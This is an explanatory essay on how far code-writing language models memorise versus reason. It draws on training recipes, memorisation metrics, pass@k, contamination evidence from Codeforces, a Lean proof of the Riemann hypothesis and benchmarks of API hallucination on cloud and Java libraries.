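# Memorisation and reasoning in language models that write code: why familiar frameworks go well and unfamiliar APIs go badly

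## What it means for a code model to remember or to reason

Code models are language models that write computer programs, given a task described in plain English or an existing project to work on. OpenAI's Codex was an early example, in 2021. Since then, code models have written fluent code for popular software such as React, which programmers use to build web pages, but have made far more mistakes with libraries that are rare, brand new or private to one company.

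Models may write worse code for unfamiliar APIs because they mostly recall code from their training data and reason very little. Another possibility is that they reason well enough but lack facts about the unfamiliar library. Reasoning here means deriving a correct program from the task, the stated rules and any feedback, without a stored solution to copy. This definition describes behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. "Memorisation" is harder to define because researchers use the word for at least four different things.

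### From public code to a coding agent

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that came next a little more probable. This stage doesn't require running the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data for Codex, which came from Python files in 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects, and totalled 159 gigabytes after filtering.

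Five years later, the training data is broader. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, used code in 370 programming languages and arranged about 600 billion tokens of it as whole repositories, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The data for this stage ends at 30 September 2025, the model's training cut-off, so it doesn't include a library released that October, however capable the model is.

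In later training, the model attempts tasks that come with tests, a machine runs the result, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to a pass more likely. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the two usual checks. Tests that failed before the repair must pass after it, and tests that already passed must still pass. Developers now produce such tasks in bulk. The Qwen Team planted bugs in working codebases and kept those that broke existing tests, which contributed to a set of about 800,000 tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 runnable environments in nine languages, and *CodeMidas* (2026) reports 5,545 tasks built from the source code of 3,185 open projects.

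This second stage rewards programs that work over programs that merely look likely, so it ought to favour reasoning. Popular software still has an advantage, though. The Qwen Team included React samples in its web-development data, rendered them in a real browser and discarded any that produced a broken page. The model therefore sees React in both stages of training.

The finished model works either as a chat model, which answers in one go, or as a coding agent, which reads files, runs code and uses the results to revise its work over many steps. An agent can open a library's documentation or source code, so it depends less on what its weights contain than a chat model does.

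### One counter, two libraries

A library is reusable code that a program calls. A framework is a larger library that also determines how the program is laid out. React is a borderline case, but it counts as a framework here. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, types and rules through which a program uses a library or service.

In the copyright case between Google and Oracle over the Java API, the US Supreme Court distinguished three kinds of code in the API, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* explains. Declaring code gives each task its name and location, a method call picks out a task, and implementing code carries it out. The dispute concerned Google's copying of the declaring code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Someone who only uses a library writes method calls, which require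 the names given in the declaring code.

Take a button that counts its own clicks. In React it looks like this:

```jsx
import { useState } from "react";

function ClickButton() {
  const [n, setN] = useState(0);
  return <button onClick={() => setN(n + 1)}>Clicks: {n}</button>;
}
```

According to React's documentation, *useState* takes an initial value and returns exactly two things, the current value and then a function that changes it and makes React draw the component again.

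Now suppose that a company has its own library, Tavo, with the same markup and the same abilities. Its state function goes by the name `morrow`, wants a label before the initial value, and returns the pair the other way round. (Tavo is invented for this purpose.)

```jsx
import { morrow } from "tavo";

function ClickButton() {
  const [setN, n] = morrow("clicks", 0);
  return <button onClick={() => setN(n + 1)}>Clicks: {n}</button>;
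}
```

The two programs differ in a couple of lines, and nothing about counting clicks would lead anyone to the second version.

| Part of the program | React | Tavo | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | `react` | `tavo` | memory or documentation |
| Name of the state function | `useState` | `morrow` | memory or documentation |
| Arguments | initial value | label, then initial value | memory or documentation |
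| Order of the returned pair | value, setter | setter, value | memory or documentation |
| When a change takes effect | at the next drawing | at the next drawing | memory or documentation |
| Start at zero, add one per click | same | same | derivable from the task |
| Control flow: a click must trigger the update | same | same | derivable from the task |
| Result of three updates in one click | same | same | derivable from the rule on timing |

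The last row shows how a fact and a derivation work together. If a programmer writes `setN(n + 1)` three times in the click handler for a "+3" button, the count goes up by only one. React's documentation explains that the setter does not change the value in code that is already running, so when `n` is 0, all three calls set it to 1. The fix is to pass a function, `setN(v => v + 1)`, which React applies to the latest pending value each time. It is a fact about the API that the setter accepts a function. Once a model has that fact and the timing rule, it can work out the rest step by step, even for a button that nobody has written before.

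### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

The distinction between the upper and lower rows of the table has a counterpart in learning theory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates arbitrary facts, which a model cannot determine from its training data, from systematic facts such as sums. The follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), uses birthdays as its standard example of arbitrary facts. No pattern links a person to a date, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

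Kalai and Vempala's result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from the prediction stage should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, which training on prediction tends to produce. For facts that appear more than once, they find no statistical reason why this stage should lead a model to make up answers.

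Like a birthday, the name `morrow` is more or less arbitrary, so a model has to have seen it to know it. `useState` is arbitrary too, but it appears very often in public code. The comparison with birthdays is a little too strict, since programmers name things by convention and a model can guess that a setter for `age` will be `setAge`. A model can therefore partly derive the names in a library that names things predictably. Argument order follows convention as well, which helps until a library breaks with it, as Tavo does.

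An API hallucination is a call to a function or parameter that does not exist, or an invalid use of a real one. A model might make up `createState` for Tavo, for example, instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Tests on code usually work the same way.

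### Four things called memorisation

In the narrowest sense, a model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it verbatim. To test this, researchers split a passage from the training data in two, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the second exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists this as discoverable memorisation. A model would meet this definition if it completed one particular blogger's click counter exactly, odd comments included. However, a model could also match an existing React counter without having stored it, because there are only so many ways to write one. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts exact copies into recitation of heavily duplicated text, reconstruction of text that follows a predictable template, and recollection of the rest.

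A model may also remember a single fact, such as the name `useState`, and use it in code that doesn't resemble any training file. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this factual memorisation and notes that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. This shouldn't count against a model, because human programmers also remember some names and look up the others.

A stored solution template is a whole answer that the model reproduces when a task looks familiar. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) gives an example from HackerRank, a site with programming exercises. Codex solved an exercise that asks for the sum of the elements of a set. When the researchers changed "sum" to "product", Codex still returned the program for the sum. It failed on 17 of 20 such variants. In the button example, the equivalent would be asking for a counter that goes down from ten and getting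 one that goes up from zero. A template does no harm when it fits the task, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, call memorisation "harmful" only when the task has changed and the model's code still resembles the old solution.

Finally, contamination is a flaw in a test whose problems or answers are in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems of their HumanEval benchmark by hand to avoid this, because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. Contamination makes a score hard to interpret, but it does not prove that the model recalled its answers, because a model may be able to derive an answer it was trained on. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly because, as Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) note in *Learned or Memorized?*, developers often keep their training data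 secret. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as how far performance falls after small changes to the prompt.

### Counterfactual memorisation

There is a cleaner definition, which asks what the model would have done had it never met the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a training example $x$ as

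$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data, with $x$ included in $S$ but not in $S'$. $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$, for instance the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The score is the expected performance on $x$ when it was in the training set minus the expected performance when it was not. If models trained on a file predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 30%, the score is 0.6. For boilerplate that both groups predict at 95%, the score is zero.

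To estimate these averages, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. The models were tiny by current standards, with about 112 million weights, and the method would be too expensive for large ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put one training run of their 32-billion-weight model at 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million, so 400 runs would cost $1.1 billion. Olmo 3 is a modest model, and its makers publish all their data, whereas outsiders have neither the data nor the training recipe for a commercial model.

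Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared versions of the same open model from before and after it trained on a given batch of code. They gave each version the opening of a function and up to 250 tokens of context. Across four models, 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions came back nearly word for word from the later version only. They then had a coding agent run the original and generated functions on the same inputs, and found that 0.3 to 3.4% of functions came back with the same behaviour but different wording, again from the later version only. In one case, the model reproduced values that a programmer had set for particular cities, inside a completely reorganised function. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the extra training may also have made the later version better at programming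 in general.

Raw counts of reproduced text overstate memorisation. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) tested whether a continuation was likely only after its own opening or also after random ones. In ordinary text from the training data of two model families, 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria had labelled memorised were merely common.

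We would learn little about React even from a perfectly measured counterfactual score. Zhang and colleagues found that templated documents with many near-copies score low, since removing one copy leaves the others in place. A React counter would therefore score close to zero even if the model only recalled it. By contrast, the only public file that used Tavo could score high on the word `morrow`. To learn whether a model could write React without having seen it, one would have to remove every trace of the framework from the training data and train again.

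### Counting successes with pass@k

Most of the evidence on code models consists of pass rates. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ programs per problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

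The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ are all failures. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. Five programs make ten pairs, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, while pass@1 is 2/5 = 0.4. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Extra samples help when a correct program is among the model's likely outputs. They may not help at all with the Tavo button, because even a hundred attempts will all fail if none contains the word `morrow`. The measure also gives no partial credit, so a program with flawless logic and one wrong name scores zero, the same as gibberish.

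Failure without documentation does not by itself show weak reasoning. A model that was never trained on Tavo code may set the count to zero, add one per click, connect the handler properly, and still fail on the first line. An excellent human programmer with no manual would fail too. Success on a common task does not by itself show strong reasoning either. A correct React counter could be a verbatim copy, a template that happened to fit, or a program that the model worked out from the rules, and all three would pass the tests.

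A result is more informative when the prompt contains the facts or the task differs from the standard version. If a model has Tavo's documentation in its prompt and still unpacks the pair in React's order, missing information can't explain the error.

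## Three explanations of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code

Hardly anyone disputes that code models have done worse with rare libraries than with popular ones, but people disagree about why. The recall view is that models mostly adapt code they saw in training. The missing-information view is that they reason well enough but lack facts about the library. The mixed view is that they both adapt code from training and reason, in proportions that depend on the task, the model and its tools.

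Which explanation is right affects what a company should do if it wants a model to write code for its private library. If the recall view is right, a better manual won't help much, and the company should train a model on its own code or move to a popular library. If the model only lacks information, a better manual may be enough.

### Recall does most of the work

According to the recall view, a model writes a program by adapting the closest example it has stored, and does badly when nothing it has stored comes close. Programmers have published millions of examples of React and almost none for many other libraries. If so, a model should do well with React, where some earlier program nearly always fits, and make up functions for a library like Tavo, the invented one from the button example. The dispute is about how models use public code, since everyone accepts that some libraries have far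 more of it than others.

Much of the theory behind this view is older than Codex. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills. This definition of intelligence accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at tasks that neither knew in advance.

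Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this distinction because developers can use large amounts of training data to make a system very good at a task while it still generalises poorly. Chess is one of his examples. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, but this doesn't follow for a machine that became good at chess in some other way. A model's fluency in React is weak evidence of intelligence for the same reason. A better test would measure how little material on Tavo a model needs before it can use the library.

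The definition implies only that skill gained from training data is poor evidence of reasoning. This does not show that reasoning is absent, so the definition does not establish the recall view.

Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles assume only knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that a model trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles would still rely on memorisation, because the training puzzles would overlap with the test. By January 2025 Chollet had softened this position. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted Chollet as writing that a system that passes the original ARC has something that "isn't pure memorized skill", although passing reveals little about how intelligent the system is. The Decoder reports that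 Chollet credited much of the progress to "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself while working on a new problem.

The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games without instructions and counts how many moves a system needs to solve a game the first time it sees it. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that current models struggled with these games because they are "reliant on memorization and retrieval". In these remarks, he claims that models rely heavily on recall, but not that they can do nothing else.

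### GPT-4 and the old Codeforces problems

Striking evidence for the recall view appeared in 2023. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that Horace He noticed GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If a problem's date made no difference, the chance that the ten problems GPT-4 solved would be exactly the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756.

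GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the newsletter AI Snake Oil tested it on programming contest problems from different parts of that year. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so the link must have come from memory. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) later tested GPT-4 more thoroughly on Codeforces problems and found the same steep drop after September 2021.

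This result is hard to explain if models only lack information. A contest problem states what the program must do and what its input looks like, and an ordinary program in a popular language can solve it. GPT-4 had the facts it needed, with no obscure library to look up, and still failed on the new problems, including the easy ones. The link is weaker evidence, because a model can memorise where a problem appeared without memorising its solution.

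However, GPT-4's failures are now old evidence. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* mentions that in 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored in the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests. A model that failed every new problem could still score that well in a simulated contest if the problems were old enough to be in its training data, though it could hardly do so in a real one. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether o1 can solve new problems.

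The recall view still has supporters. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, argue that models' coding abilities come "from memorization rather than reasoning". Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, report that top models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11% in deliberately strange languages with very little public code.

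Some programmers have come to the same conclusion from experience. AkitaOnRails' *When Do LLMs Fail at Programming?*, a blog post from May 2025, describes an attempt to build a small chat program with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then near the top of the benchmarks. The program had to be written in Zig, a young language whose syntax still changes, and call llama.cpp, a C++ library for running language models. The blogger theorised that models do well by copying code they have seen many times.

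Gemini wrote the build script flawlessly, and the blogger guessed that the training data contained plenty of similar scripts. Its Zig code was out of date, and adding pages from the official documentation fixed some of the errors, which suggests that the model had lacked information. But Gemini still got types wrong and declared functions that the program didn't need, even though its prompt included llama.cpp's header file, which lists the library's functions and their types. After four or five hours and more than $50, the program could open a chat but couldn't get an answer from the model it was meant to run. The blogger also warns against giving a project a name like "my-react", because a model will keep confusing it with the real React.

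### Models reason but lack information

The missing-information explanation is that models lack facts they can't work out, such as arbitrary names like `morrow`. Human programmers have to look these up too. The systems programmer antirez wrote at the start of 2024 about countless hours spent searching for documentation and learning needlessly complicated APIs. Needing to do this doesn't mean programmers can't reason. If models do well once they have the documentation, the gap between React and Tavo comes from what they know, and they may reason equally well about both.

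A simple calculation shows how large a gap missing facts can cause on their own. Suppose that a program depends on $k$ facts about an API, that the model gets each fact right with probability $p$, and that with all the facts right it gets the rest of the program right with probability $q$. If the errors are independent,

$$P(\text{success}) = q\,p^{k}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 10. For a popular framework, with $p$ at 0.99, the model succeeds 81% of the time. For a rare library, with the same $q$ but $p$ at 0.7, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. Errors are not really independent, since a model that knows one function of a library probably knows others. Still, a model that doesn't know some of a library's names can appear unable to program at all.

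The disagreement with the recall view is about $q$. Suppose a manual raises $p$ to 0.99 for the rare library too. If the model only lacked information, its success rate should rise to the same 81%. If $q$ was high for React only because the model had a suitable program to adapt, $q$ will be lower for the rare library. If $q$ were 0.3, for instance, the model would succeed 27% of the time with the manual.

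*Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (Willison, 2026) is the best-known statement of the optimistic case. Programmers had worried that models would push everyone towards the tools best represented in the training data. Willison thinks this was accurate a couple of years earlier, when models seemed much better at Python and JavaScript than at less common languages, but doubts that it still holds for the latest models in good coding agents. Willison has written several brand-new command-line tools, and agents get excellent results with them after being told to read the help text. Contrary to Willison's expectations, agents also cope with existing projects that use private or very new libraries, because they read the existing code, pick up its patterns, then test and fix their own work.

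This is one experienced programmer's report, with no count of failures. It also doesn't rule out the recall view. An agent in an existing project can find working examples of the private library and may adapt the nearest one. That wouldn't be recall, since the example is in the prompt and was never in the training data, but the agent wouldn't be deriving the code from the library's rules either. A manual that states the rules and gives no examples would be a harder test.

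The difference between Willison's experience and the Zig project has several possible causes. They were ten months apart, and models and agents improved in that time. Willison's agents also had a help text or working code to read, whereas the Zig programmer found very little documentation on the bug that ended the project. Missing information can explain that failure, but not the wrong types.

Willison also separates how well a model uses a tool from whether it would choose the tool. In a study he cites, Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati prompted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than 2,000 times and found that a few products, such as Stripe for payments, had a near monopoly in their categories. So an agent may use an obscure library competently when told to but never suggest it. Some software makers, including Vercel and Supabase, already treat the problem as a lack of information and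 publish official "skills", which are instructions for agents on how to use their products.

### A proof that nobody could have retrieved

A correct answer that did not exist before the model produced it would also be evidence against the recall view, because the model can't have retrieved it. New mathematics is a good place to look for such answers, since a computer can check whether a proof is right.

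On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge did not write a conventional paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

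The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors, had accepted the result.

Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to copy from its training data. The only known rival was a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a distinct attempt that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Claude's proof builds on Mathlib and on generations of published work, so recall no doubt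 supplied many of the pieces, but something had to combine them in a way that nobody had before.

Some of that reasoning was Alpöge's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects to the story that AI did it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over months. His objection is fair, and it makes it hard to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. But human guidance doesn't explain every such result. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models solved a famous open problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

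These results rule out the strongest form of the recall view, which holds that models can only reproduce what they have seen. Aaronson (2026) makes the same point ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title uses a dismissive name for language models from 2021.

The proof doesn't show that models write routine code by reasoning. A mathematician who can prove a deep theorem will still recite the quadratic formula from memory, because that's quicker. Likewise, a model that can produce new mathematics may well write a React counter by recalling one. Williams raises a different doubt, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. That would limit what we can infer from the proof about planning a wedding, but not about programming.

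The proof is also more directly relevant to unfamiliar code because it is itself a program. Williams reckons that it is probably longer than all the Lean that humans had ever written, and Codex trained on vastly more Python than that. If success depended closely on the amount of human-written code, Lean should have been a poor choice of language. But Lean isn't as unfamiliar as a private library, because Mathlib and its documentation are public. Developers can also train models on Lean that other models write, since a machine can check it, so models could have seen much more Lean than humans have written.

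### A mixture that varies

On the mixed view, models learn procedures as well as particular programs. After thousands of examples of looping over a list or updating a counter, a model can carry out the procedure on a list or counter it has never seen. It also stores names, whole solutions and habits. Most programs use all of these, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code should vary with the task, the model and the tools, and no single figure for how much is memorised will hold in general. Attribution studies, which estimate how far individual training documents influenced an output, are one way to test whether a model has learned the procedures.

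antirez held an early version of this view. In the post from the start of 2024, GPT-4 wrote a program that grouped Airbnb bookings by apartment and month and worked out average prices. It had surely seen similar programs, but almost certainly not one for that file format and that grouping. antirez concluded that models can blend what they have seen, within limits.

The limits showed up in lower-level code. antirez asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter needs several hash functions that behave independently, but the ones GPT-4 wrote were too similar. It did much better when asked directly for a function with independent outputs, so it could manage this step in isolation but left it out of the larger program. antirez also gave GPT-4 the code that unpacks a compressed data format and asked it to describe the format. The answer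 was useless, even though the prompt contained all the facts it needed.

Those failures were GPT-4's, and antirez expected models to handle the data format within months. antirez also wrote that most programming consists of the same things in slightly different forms and doesn't require much reasoning, an observation that has held up better. AI Snake Oil made the related point in 2023 that even if a model hasn't seen a particular problem, it has seen similar ones, and can solve it with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Familiarity may therefore reduce the reasoning a task requires without eliminating it.

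Later work has tried to measure the mixture of memorisation and reasoning. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) tested models on altered programs and on programs sampled from a small special-purpose language, to avoid anything in the training data. The reasoning models of the time generalised surprisingly well. The paper also cautions that testing models on problems from after their training cut-off may not be enough. A new problem can be a close copy of an old one, so success on new Codeforces problems is weaker evidence that a model can generalise. Djiré and colleagues treat memorisation as a matter of degree. They define a model's "memorization advantage" as the gap in performance between inputs it has probably seen and inputs it has not, and measure it for eight open code models on 19 benchmarks.

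*E2E-SWE* (2026) tests current models by asking agents to build whole working projects from scratch, each based on a public GitHub repository that may have been in the training data. It checks for copying by comparing the agents' code with the original in runs of twelve tokens. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had an overlap above 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and above 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never got above 50%. Twelve tokens is only about a line of code, so programming conventions must account for some of the overlap, but they can't easily explain why the models differ on the same tasks.

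Recall has not faded as models have improved. Claude Fable 5 and the two Opus models, which are among the most capable of 2026, reproduced the most code. But even their overlap was at or below 50% on roughly five tasks in six. A large overlap was also far from a guarantee that the finished project worked, since a model can remember much of a codebase and still have to fit the parts together.

The mixed view is the easiest of the three to believe, partly because almost any result fits "some of each". It is useful only if its supporters say in advance where recall should dominate and by how much. A reasonable version would predict that recall matters most for weak models working without tools on common tasks, and least for strong agents that can read a manual and run their code. That version would be wrong if strong agents with good documentation still failed on simple tasks.

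### What each explanation predicts

Comparing popular libraries with rare ones is the most obvious test but the least informative, because all three explanations predict that success rises with exposure. They do differ on which kinds of error should increase as a library gets rarer. The remaining tests distinguish the explanations better because they hold the facts or the logic fixed and change something else.

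Someone could give a model documentation that contradicts what it remembers, such as a React manual modified so that `useState` returns the setter first, as `morrow` does in Tavo. If the model still writes the pair in the usual order, its memory has overridden the manual. The predictions below are for fairly pure versions of each view, and few people would accept every prediction in a column.

| Test | Recall does most of the work | Models lack information | The two are mixed |
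|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure:** popular and rare libraries, no documentation | Success falls steeply with rarity, and the program's logic suffers along with the names | Success falls, but the errors are in names, arguments and other facts | Success falls, less so for strong models and for libraries with predictable names |
| **Unseen problems:** new tasks in a familiar language | A sharp drop, even on easy problems | Little or no drop, because the task states the facts | A drop that grows with distance from known problems and shrinks in better models |
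| **Changed names:** familiar functions under new names, with the new names in the prompt | A large drop, and the old names keep coming back | Almost no drop | A small drop for strong models, larger for weak ones and in long programs |
| **Supplied documentation:** a rare library with its manual | Most of the gap remains | Most of the gap closes | The gap narrows, depending on the manual and the difficulty of the task |
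| **Contradictory documentation:** a manual that changes a familiar rule | The model follows its memory | The model follows the manual | The model usually follows the manual but slips where the habit is strongest |
| **Near-unknown languages with tools:** the agent can read a manual and run its code | Failure continues however many attempts the agent makes | Success approaches the level in Python | Strong agents solve many tasks with more attempts than in Python, and weak ones fail |

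## How closely success follows exposure: web frameworks, libraries and cloud APIs

In the exposure test, the simplest of these, researchers count how often an API appears in public code, ask models to use it, and check whether they make more mistakes with rarer APIs. Models from 2024 made mistakes much more often with rarer APIs. The gap between common and rare web frameworks has since narrowed a great deal, although it is hard to say why.

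### Frequent and rare cloud APIs

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out storage and computing power, which programs control through APIs with a huge number of functions. Only a few of these functions are widely used, so a researcher can compare common and rare functions within the same family of libraries.

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this purpose, CloudAPIBench, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Each of its 622 short Python tasks contains some imports, a few variables and a comment describing the next step, then stops just before the call. In one task, the next step is to mark stored files ("blobs" in Microsoft's terminology) for deletion, and the code ends with `response = client.`. The correct continuation is `delete_blobs` with its one required argument.

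To estimate exposure, they counted how often functions with each API's name appear in relevant files of The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of training code. They classed APIs that appeared at most 10 times as low-frequency, 11 to 100 times as medium-frequency, and more than 100 times as high-frequency. The count is a good measure of exposure for the StarCoder2 models, which trained on that collection, but it is only a proxy in the case of GPT-4o, whose training data is secret.

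A call passes if it fits the API's signature. Jain and colleagues made a dummy function with the same required and optional arguments and checked whether Python would accept the model's call to it. The score doesn't depend on whether the values make sense or the rest of the program works.

| Model | HumanEval, % solved | Frequent APIs, % valid | Medium, % valid | Rare APIs, % valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
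| StarCoder2-3B | 31.4 | 84.4 | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 44.2 | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 32.1 | 79.0 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.5 | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

All twelve models in the study did best on frequent APIs and worst on rare ones. Model size made little difference for frequent APIs, where even a model with 1.3 billion weights wrote valid calls 79% of the time. It made far more difference for rare APIs, which suggests that larger models need fewer examples to remember a function.

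In the table, GPT-4o beat DeepSeekCoder-33B by 38 points on HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, but by less than four on rare APIs. Calling a rare API correctly therefore seems to depend mostly on having memorised its names and arguments rather than on general programming skill, and GPT-4o hadn't memorised many more of these than DeepSeekCoder-33B had. Some of GPT-4o's 103 correct answers on the 267 rare APIs may not come from memorisation, since a model can infer `delete_blobs` from a comment about deleting blobs.

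None of this favours the missing-information view over the recall view, because a test that scores a single call can't show whether the logic of a longer program would also have been worse. The experiments with documentation are more useful for deciding between the two views.

### Adding the right page, and the wrong one

Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, one of the smaller models they tested, varying amounts of documentation for exactly the function it needed. Without documentation, 41.8% of its calls were valid across all 622 tasks. The function's name alone raised this to 52.7%. The name plus a list of required and optional arguments, about 53 tokens in total, raised it to 86.8%. The full page took 685 tokens and added only two more percentage points.

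That average covers frequent and rare APIs together, but it gives a minimum for the rare ones. A score of 86.8% means 540 valid calls. Even if the model got all 355 frequent and medium calls right, it must also have got at least 185 of the 267 rare ones right. That is at least 69%, compared with 12% without documentation.

Most of the failures on rare APIs disappeared once StarCoder2-3B, a small and fairly weak model, had a line or two of facts in its prompt, as the missing-information view predicts. But the task requires very little reasoning. With the name and argument list in the prompt, the model mainly has to copy the name and fill in the arguments. The result therefore shows that it could use a fact when it had one, but not that it could build a program out of twenty such facts.

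In practice, a search tool has to find the right documentation page first. Jain and colleagues simulated one that returned the right page half of the time and some other page otherwise. With this tool, StarCoder2-3B still improved from 12% to 46% on rare APIs, but fell from 84% to 67% on frequent ones. GPT-4o gained less and lost more, rising from 39% to 48% on rare APIs and falling from 94% to 55% on frequent ones.

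With this search tool, GPT-4o's scores on frequent, medium and rare APIs were 55%, 53% and 48%. A model that trusted every page it received would score about the same, because half of the pages were right. On the strongest version of the recall view, memory should have won whenever the model had a well-rehearsed answer. Here the most capable model in the study gave up correct memories for irrelevant text. (A page about the wrong function is not the same as a manual that contradicts what a model remembers about the right one, so this settles less than it may seem to.)

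Jain and colleagues addressed this by fetching documentation only when the model's confidence was below 0.8 or the function didn't exist. They measured confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any piece of the function's name. With this system, GPT-4o needed documentation for only 3% of frequent calls and 51% of rare ones, and its overall rate of valid calls rose from 66% to 75%, even with the unreliable search tool. The probabilities were therefore a fairly good indicator of when the model was guessing, although without the system it wrote the guess anyway. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess because they get no credit for answering "I don't know".

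### Obscure corners of Java

Exposure varies even within a famous library. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models to list up to five methods, with return types and parameters, for each of the 2,397 classes in the Java 8 standard library, and repeated each request ten times. GPT-3.5 got 58% of its answers wrong, and two smaller code models, MagiCoder and DeepSeek Coder, got 84% and 83% wrong.

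One wrong parameter type made an answer incorrect, but more than three quarters of the errors were method names that didn't exist. When asked about the class for handling arrays, one model suggested `createCompatibleGraphics()`, apparently a garbled version of the real `createCompatibleImage()`, which has nothing to do with arrays.

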